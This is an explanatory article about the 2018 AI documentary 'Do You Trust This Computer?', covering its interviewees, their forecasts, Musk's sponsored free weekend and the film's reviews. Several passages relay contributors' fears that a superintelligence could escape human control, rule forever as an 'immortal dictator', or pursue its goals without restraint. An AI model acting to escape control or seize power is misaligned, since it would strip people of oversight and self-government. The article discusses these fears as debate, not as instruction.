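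Musk's last words in the film are about an "immortal dictator". He says the least frightening future he can think of is one with "democratized" AI, because a company or small group with a godlike superintelligence could take over the world. A human dictator eventually dies, he says, but an AI would live forever. His argument shifts from the danger that a few people will use a superintelligence to rule everyone else to the danger that the superintelligence itself will rule. Spreading AI widely might help with the first danger but does little about the second, and Russell's warning about open-weight models suggests that it creates dangers of its own.

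The film doesn't include Musk's argument for regulation, which he was making forcefully at the time. Specktor (2018), in *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'*, quoted him as saying, "Public risks require public oversight." At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, Musk said a public body should confirm that everyone was developing AI safely (Preliasco, 2018, *Our Last Innovation?*).

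Musk went on to found his own AI company, xAI, in 2023. He also sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Russell gave pre-trial testimony in that case on 2 December 2025, and PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* describes an exchange about extinction from that testimony.

### Kurzweil's optimism

Kurzweil presents the most hopeful view in the film but has very little time to explain it. He says the main use of intelligent machines will be "to extend our own intelligence", that people will understand ageing and stop it, and that merging with AI is the closest they can come to God. CleanTechnica lists him only as a futurist, although he was a director of engineering at Google, the company that Musk and Barrat criticise most.

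His position has hardly changed. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he calls AI "a way of us expanding who we are". He now advises Subsense, a company developing brain-computer interfaces, so he too has an interest in the idea. He told Hopewell (2026), in *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*, that ageing could stop being a one-way process within about a decade. According to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026), he still expects people to merge with AI by 2045 and multiply their intelligence up to a millionfold.

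The same Fortune article quotes an objection from the philosopher Susan Schneider that nobody raises in the film. She argues that after enough changes to the brain, "the person who remains may not even be you," in which case merging with AI could kill the people it was supposed to save.

### Nolan, Kaplan and Kosinski

Nolan has no technical background in AI and appears as a storyteller. He complains that Hollywood has dulled the public to the danger, and the film's street interviews slightly support him. When passers-by explain why they don't trust their computers, they mention webcams and data sent to Apple, but nobody mentions a takeover. Nolan also argues that mediocre people have changed history and that "it won't take a genius AI to do the same thing." This argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on superintelligence.

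Nolan sounded cooler about AI in 2026, telling WIRED in *Fallout Producer Jonathan Nolan on AI* that this was a "frothy moment". He thought AI would help new film-makers more than Hollywood blockbusters. A summary of the interview, *Jonathan Nolan outlines his approach to AI in creative work*, adds that he won't use AI for creative writing and wants visible watermarks on AI-generated video, so that nobody mistakes fake footage of public figures for real footage. He had the same worry about fairly crude AI in the film.

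Kaplan says nobody knows what it would mean for a robot to be conscious, and then that there is "no such thing". These statements don't fit together very well, since somebody who doesn't know what would count as a conscious robot can't be sure there isn't one. He also calls machines "natural psychopaths", meaning that they have no feelings to restrain them and will pursue whatever goal they have. That description doesn't depend on whether any robot is conscious.

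AI companies have since tried to give their systems something like a conscience. In a blog post quoted by Fortune, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company encourages its model, Claude, to think of itself as "an ethical but balanced and thoughtful person". Altman said in a podcast interview, quoted in the same article, that he got nervous about developers who think training can safely continue because "their model is a nice guy". Debate over AI consciousness has also become more active. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many researchers to take conscious AI seriously relatively soon, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI agrees with Kaplan that today's systems aren't conscious. Kaplan published an introduction to generative AI in 2024.

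Kosinski says computers can build an intimate profile of a person from a Spotify playlist or a list of Amazon purchases. He says his team is training networks to infer political views, intelligence and sexual orientation from a photograph of a face, and that in some countries this could be "an issue of life and death".

Kosinski and Yilun Wang published their study of faces and sexual orientation in 2018. Given photographs of a gay man and a straight man from a dating site, their program could in effect tell which was which 81 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for human judges. Critics replied that it might be picking up glasses, facial hair and camera angles more than anything about the face itself. The 81 per cent figure also applies only to such pairs. In a crowd with few gay men, the program would wrongly pick out many straight ones. But Kosinski's warning still holds, because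 a government that persecuted people on this evidence would be dangerous even if the program was often wrong.

He later studied language models. In a 2024 paper he reported that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of tasks about other people's false beliefs, roughly as many as six-year-olds do.

### Disagreements that nobody argues out

CleanTechnica noted that the contributors are interviewed separately rather than together as a panel. Several of them disagree about important things, but the film leaves out most of these disagreements.

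The largest disagreement is about whether AI will remain an extension of its users. El Kaliouby calls it a "human/machine partnership" and Kurzweil expects it to make people smarter, while Russell and Barrat worry about machines that people can't control. The two sides have different kinds of systems in mind. El Kaliouby's example is a phone that remembers numbers, which has no plans of its own, so it doesn't show what would happen with a system that does. She and Kurzweil would need to explain why more capable AI would stay like the phone, and Russell and Barrat why anyone would build something else. Barrat at least gives a reason, since he thinks developers will be too excited to anticipate losing control.

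Nolan's remarks in the passage on merging are also misleading, because they sound like support for Musk's solution. He calls humans "the last analog object in a digital universe" and says their input and output are limited. But when he shared a stage with Musk at South by Southwest, he said, "I'm keeping my brain air-gapped," according to GeekWire. An air-gapped computer has no connection to any network.

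Phoenix and Urban disagree about Google. Urban calls it "a giant beast in the making", and Phoenix then says that its algorithms are largely 1980s technology and "just a computation". Both could be right, because old methods can become powerful with enough data and computing power. Earlier in the film, Tegmark gives this as the main reason for the recent breakthroughs, but nobody connects his explanation to their disagreement.

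Tegmark argues that if it will take 20 years to figure out how to keep AI beneficial, the work should start today. Horvitz later predicts machines beyond human control, asks whether people should worry and says, "I'm not sure it's going to help." He probably didn't mean that preparation was pointless, since he had launched a hundred-year study of AI's effects at Stanford in 2014.

### Four forecasts

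Musk says "We have five years," without saying until what, and in his next sentence says that superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, "One hundred percent." If he meant five years until superintelligence, he was wrong. Five years from the premiere ended in April 2023, when the best language models were impressive but far from outperforming every human at nearly everything. It would also be odd to predict superintelligence within five years and then add that it would arrive in his lifetime. He may have meant five years to prepare, which is hard to test. The lifetime forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2018. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reported that Silicon Valley's leaders thought AI was now driving change faster than humans could keep up.

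Ferrucci's prediction held up better. He expected that within three to five years a computer would be able to learn on its own "how to understand", in a way similar to the human mind. He probably said this in 2016 or 2017, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so his timing was roughly right if language models understand anything. By 2026 they could handle unfamiliar problems well enough that it was hard to deny that they had understanding in a practical sense. How closely they resemble a human mind is still an open question.

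Ferrucci complains in the film that language AI looks at "how the words appear in the context of other words" instead of building logical models of the world. The way language models learned would have surprised him, because they were trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, a much larger version of the approach he was criticising.

Ng made the most careful forecast. He said a 40-year career in radiology "just reading images" could be a challenge for new graduates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, went much further in 2016, saying people should stop training radiologists. Hinton was wrong. In 2025, American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, and hospitals were short of radiologists. Ng's forecast can't be judged yet, because three decades of the 40 years remain. He was also talking only about reading images, while radiologists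 carry out procedures and advise other doctors too.

Barrat was the least careful. He said of America's four million professional drivers, "They're unemployed soon." Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and driverless trucks have started commercial routes in Texas. But the United States still had more than two million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, and its Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number to grow over the following decade. Thrun, who had led Google's self-driving car project, made a similar prediction about Uber and Lyft drivers but gave no date.

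## How was the film released and received?

*Do You Trust This Computer?* premiered on 5 April 2018 at the Regency Village Theatre in Westwood, Los Angeles. Musk attended with Nolan, according to Slashdot's *Elon Musk Is Paying For Free Streaming of a New Documentary about AI Dangers*. The film then ran at Laemmle's Monica Film Center in Santa Monica. Digital Trends' *Documentary 'Do You Trust This Computer?' free to stream* (2018) places the premiere at the Monica, but that looks like a mistake, because the press release from Cinetic Media and Papercut Films lists the Regency for the premiere and the Monica for the later run.

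### Musk's free weekend

After the premiere, the companies announced that Musk was paying for anyone to watch the film free on its website that weekend. "I think it's important that a lot people see this movie," Musk said in the announcement, which BroadwayWorld published. He tweeted the link to his 21 million followers on Friday morning, as Brown reported in *Elon Musk Urges People to Watch Chris Paine's A.I. Movie*.

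According to the announcement, the offer would end at midnight on Saturday, but Musk tweeted that it would end on Sunday night. Musk's date seems to be right. Valdosta State University's *Elon Musk Wants You to Watch 'Do You Trust This Computer?'* (2018), a blog post dated Sunday 8 April, still describes the film as free "until later tonight". By Monday the film cost $3.99 to rent, according to the technology blog The Loop.

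This was an odd way to open a film that Paine had made for cinemas, because people in Santa Monica could buy a ticket or watch it at home for free. But it reached far more people than a single cinema could have.

It is hard to say how much bigger the audience was, because the reported figures conflict. Musk tweeted on the Saturday that the film had had 5 million views in 36 hours. That summer the producers told Messenger Mountain News, a local paper in the hills west of Los Angeles, that the website had attracted 14 million visitors and the film 1.4 million viewings, less than a third of Musk's figure.

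Musk and the producers may have been counting different things. The newspaper's reporter watched the film through a Facebook link, and Facebook counted a view after three seconds, so Musk's number could include many people who scrolled past. The producers' figure is more believable, since they had no reason to make their audience look small, but it probably leaves out people who watched elsewhere. The Loop's writer suspected that the full copies on YouTube were bootlegs. Paine later confirmed to The Pitt News that the film was on YouTube but didn't say who had uploaded it. Nobody has published an independent count.

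Even 1.4 million viewings is a lot for a documentary. *Who Killed the Electric Car?* took about $1.7 million in American cinemas, or roughly a quarter of a million tickets. Musk paid an unknown sum for the larger audience. Neither the announcement nor the reports in Fortune, GeekWire and Digital Trends gave a figure.

### Cinemas, festivals and classrooms

The film's European premiere was on 2 June 2018, probably at CinemAmbiente, an environmental film festival in Turin and the only festival listed on The Film Collaborative's page for the film. The page also lists an IREN Audience Award. Iren is an Italian utility company, so the award very likely came from the same festival.

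The film opened in New York on 17 August for a week at Cinema Village. The run led to a second round of reviews, including in The New York Times and The Hollywood Reporter, four months after the free weekend. In the autumn the film played at the Napa Valley Film Festival in California, and Paine later joined a panel with professors after a screening at the University of Pittsburgh.

Cinetic Media handled international sales. McMahon wrote in December 2018 that Sony was distributing the film in the United States, but little else supports this. Rotten Tomatoes lists a streaming release date of 3 January 2019, which could mark the start of a new deal, but Apple TV lists Papercut Films as the studio and doesn't mention Sony. McMahon may have been thinking of Sony Pictures Classics, which released Paine's first electric-car film.

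Roco Films licenses the documentary to schools and other groups. Its options include a public screening with a DVD, a link that works for 72 hours, and continuing access for a whole institution. Roco was still offering these in June 2026, and Apple TV still had a page for the film that November.

### How the film became Musk's warning

The free weekend also influenced what journalists wrote about. In *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again*, Ducharme (2018) treated the documentary mainly as Musk's latest occasion to warn about AI. She wrote in Fortune that his criticism "got literary" when he tweeted the *Frankenstein* line about creator and master. The film opens with that line, so Musk was probably just quoting the film he was promoting.

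GeekWire called Musk's "immortal dictator" remark the "money quote". Ducharme and Digital Trends repeated it, and Specktor's article put it in the headline. Nerdist wrote that Musk was "turning up the volume of his message" by sponsoring the film. Readers could have taken the film for Musk's own documentary, although Russell and three other contributors speak more often than he does. GeekWire mentioned Russell only in a list of names, but it did point readers to a different view of AI from Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI.

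Musk had a stake in the film's subject through Neuralink and OpenAI's rivalry with DeepMind. There is no evidence that he had any say over the film's content, which was finished by the time of the announcement, and he paid openly. The arrangement would be harder to defend if he had influenced the content or hidden his payment.

 

But the money still mattered, because Musk was choosing which film about AI a million or more people would see for free. He chose one that ends with his case for merging with machines and singles out DeepMind for suspicion. A documentary that challenged him about his businesses would have been much less likely to get a free weekend. Some of the coverage even ended up promoting his remedy. Brown wrote that Neuralink "could hold the answer" to the problems the film raises.

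Paine doesn't seem to have discussed the payment in public. The closest he came to a reply was telling The Pitt News that contributors such as Musk and el Kaliouby had "a lot of vested interest in seeing that the technology be beneficial". That supports taking el Kaliouby's worries seriously, since her company gained nothing from frightening people, but less so Musk's, since fear of AI gave people a reason to want what Neuralink hoped to sell. In the same interview, Paine said that "five guys at Google, two guys at Facebook, the NSA and China" shouldn't be in charge of AI, but he didn't include Musk.

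### A good introduction, but for whom?

Reviews were mixed to favourable. Rotten Tomatoes counts 69 per cent of its 13 reviews as positive, but with so few, a change to one would move the score by nearly eight points.

Most critics found the film easy to watch but not very deep, though they differed over how much that mattered. Ken Jaworowski of The New York Times called it "a sleek and engaging watch", and John DeFore of The Hollywood Reporter found it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject. The Los Angeles Times review described it as engaging and alarming but "breezy to a fault", with too little time for the speakers to get past the basics. The Village Voice's *Elon Musk and Others Ask, "Do You Trust This Computer?"* compared its depth to that of the Sunday papers. Vice's *'Do You Trust This Computer' Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing About AI* criticized Paine for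 visiting research laboratories only long enough for "a meet and greet" with a robot.

Much of this disagreement is about the audience. The blog J.B. Spins (2018) found the film shallow and stitched together, but conceded that it might be a revelation to newcomers. The Messenger Mountain News reporter, one such newcomer, watched it alone at night, was terrified, and learned more than she had expected to care about. David Farnor of the British site VODzilla rated his fear at five before the film and seven afterwards.

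An introduction can be simple without being wrong, though, and newcomers are least able to spot mistakes. Alan Ng of Film Threat, who gave the film eight out of ten, wrote that "everyone and everything comes off as credible". That could be a problem, because the film misled even MaryAnn Johanson of the site Flick Filosopher, a sceptical viewer who followed the subject. She reported as fact that DeepMind's AI was the world's best player of both Go and poker and had administrator-level access to Google's servers. The first error comes from the way Paine edited the games sequence, and the second from Musk. Her review is decent evidence for The Verge's verdict, quoted by Telescope Film, that the film is "more misleading than informative".

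Johanson complained that the film is "frustratingly scattershot". She thought it mixed two separate problems, AI surpassing people and people abusing others' personal data, without quite connecting them. She suggested a television series instead, and Paine reportedly said something similar to a screening audience a few months later.

CleanTechnica traced some of the confusion to the word "AI". Because Paine interviewed the contributors separately, they never had to agree on a definition, and the broadest one in the film would cover every computer since the 1940s. The reviewer advised ignoring the label and asking what each machine can do. This is good advice for watching the film, since a surgical robot, a trading program and a superintelligence have little in common. Paine was aware of the difficulty, and told The Pitt News that the idea of AI "changes for every generation" and that people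 in the 1830s would have applied it to a machine that could beat them at chess.

Other reviews criticized the film's style. The Village Voice disliked the "bleep-bloop sounds", and The Critical Movie Critics found the film "melodramatically heavy-handed". Nonfics said it lacked the characters and storylines of *Revenge of the Electric Car* and expected it to be out of date within months. Its examples have dated, but its subject is still current, and in May 2025 Cybercrime Magazine recommended it as a documentary that sounded as if it had just come out.

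### Should Paine have pressed his contributors harder?

Vice's reviewer raised a more serious objection than shallowness, saying that Paine let the people building AI talk about its dangers as though they were bystanders. The review gives two examples. El Kaliouby shows her emotion-reading software to schoolchildren, but nobody mentions that Affectiva was developing it to help companies advertise. Gourley predicts that AI will displace millions of workers, but Paine doesn't ask about Gourley's own company, Primer, whose early customers included Walmart and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. The reviewer asked why these people spoke of the future as inevitable when they were "in the best position to do something about it".

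The Village Voice also noted that Paine left out subjects such as Silicon Valley's lack of diversity and the way the economy favours "tech titans like Musk" over ethical considerations.

Paine's difficulty in getting interviews is a partial defence. Executives who took months to persuade might have refused if they had expected hard questions. But Paine could have named their customers without their cooperation, using captions like those already in the film.

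In a Guardian interview quoted by Spirituality & Practice, Paine said the aim was to find out "which anxieties are well-founded, and what's just fear". That is a good aim, but it would have required more questions like Vice's, because viewers need to know who benefits from each fear to judge whether it is well-founded.

### "Filmmakers don't have all the answers"

Even critics who liked the film wanted it to offer solutions. Roger Moore of Movie Nation reviewed it favourably but missed the "action" step that usually ends a persuasive speech. Anderson, in *Parents' Guide to Do You Trust This Computer?*, summed it up as "scares, not solutions". J.B. Spins was relieved that Paine at least thought human extinction "would be a bad thing", and suggested asking for some ideas next time. Johanson said the film left out work already under way to address problems such as job losses.

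Nonfics noted that the film contains a practical proposal, the international regulation of autonomous weapons, but puts it in the middle, where viewers could easily take it for a lost cause. The film ends with Musk and the idea of humans merging with AI.

Paine answered this criticism in the interview with McMahon. "I believe filmmakers don't have all the answers," he said, adding that audiences could do their own work when given a credible, well-told story. It's a reasonable position for a film that sets out to raise a question. But when McMahon asked how people could slow things down, Paine had a list ready:

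- a ban on autonomous weapons
- "democratization of AI"
- regulation of data and of efforts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks
- more women in the field
- public education, and exposure of "hidden AI everywhere"

So the film left out solutions by choice. These ideas are simple, and several contributors could have argued for them on camera. The film also features few women despite the call for more, though the pressures Paine described on women in AI may explain part of that.

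Two of the measures seem to conflict, because advanced AI would be harder to regulate if everyone had it. Paine partly resolved this when he told The Pitt News that he wanted to democratise the technology "so that everyone can have a say in where it's headed". That is about sharing decisions, which doesn't require giving everyone the most powerful systems.

In his director's statement of August 2018, Paine seemed to put most of his faith in public pressure. He wrote that "awareness and outcry" were making a real difference. He cited California's new data-privacy law, a pledge by 160 AI companies not to make lethal autonomous weapons, and the protests by Google employees that helped end the company's work on Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to help find targets for drones.

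Maven turned out to be a poor example, because the outcry led Google to leave but the Pentagon continued the work with other contractors. In February 2024, the Pentagon used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria.

### A successor with better access

Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* (2026) covers similar ground in a more personal way. Unlike Paine, Roher appears in his own film, as a man about to become a father who wonders what sort of world his child will inherit, according to a Salon review quoted on Rotten Tomatoes. The fears are at least as stark as in Paine's film. RogerEbert.com's *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review* reports the technology critic Tristan Harris saying that some friends who work on AI risk don't expect their children to reach high school. Roher also found it easier to get powerful people to talk,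 but this didn't satisfy the critics. Pulliam-Moore (2026), in *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece for doomers and accelerationists alike*, thought the film had "too much access and not enough thought", which is close to Vice's complaint about Paine. Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* objected that it gave the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky equal standing. Almost the opposite objection applies to Paine's film, which leans towards alarm and shows little disagreement among its contributors.
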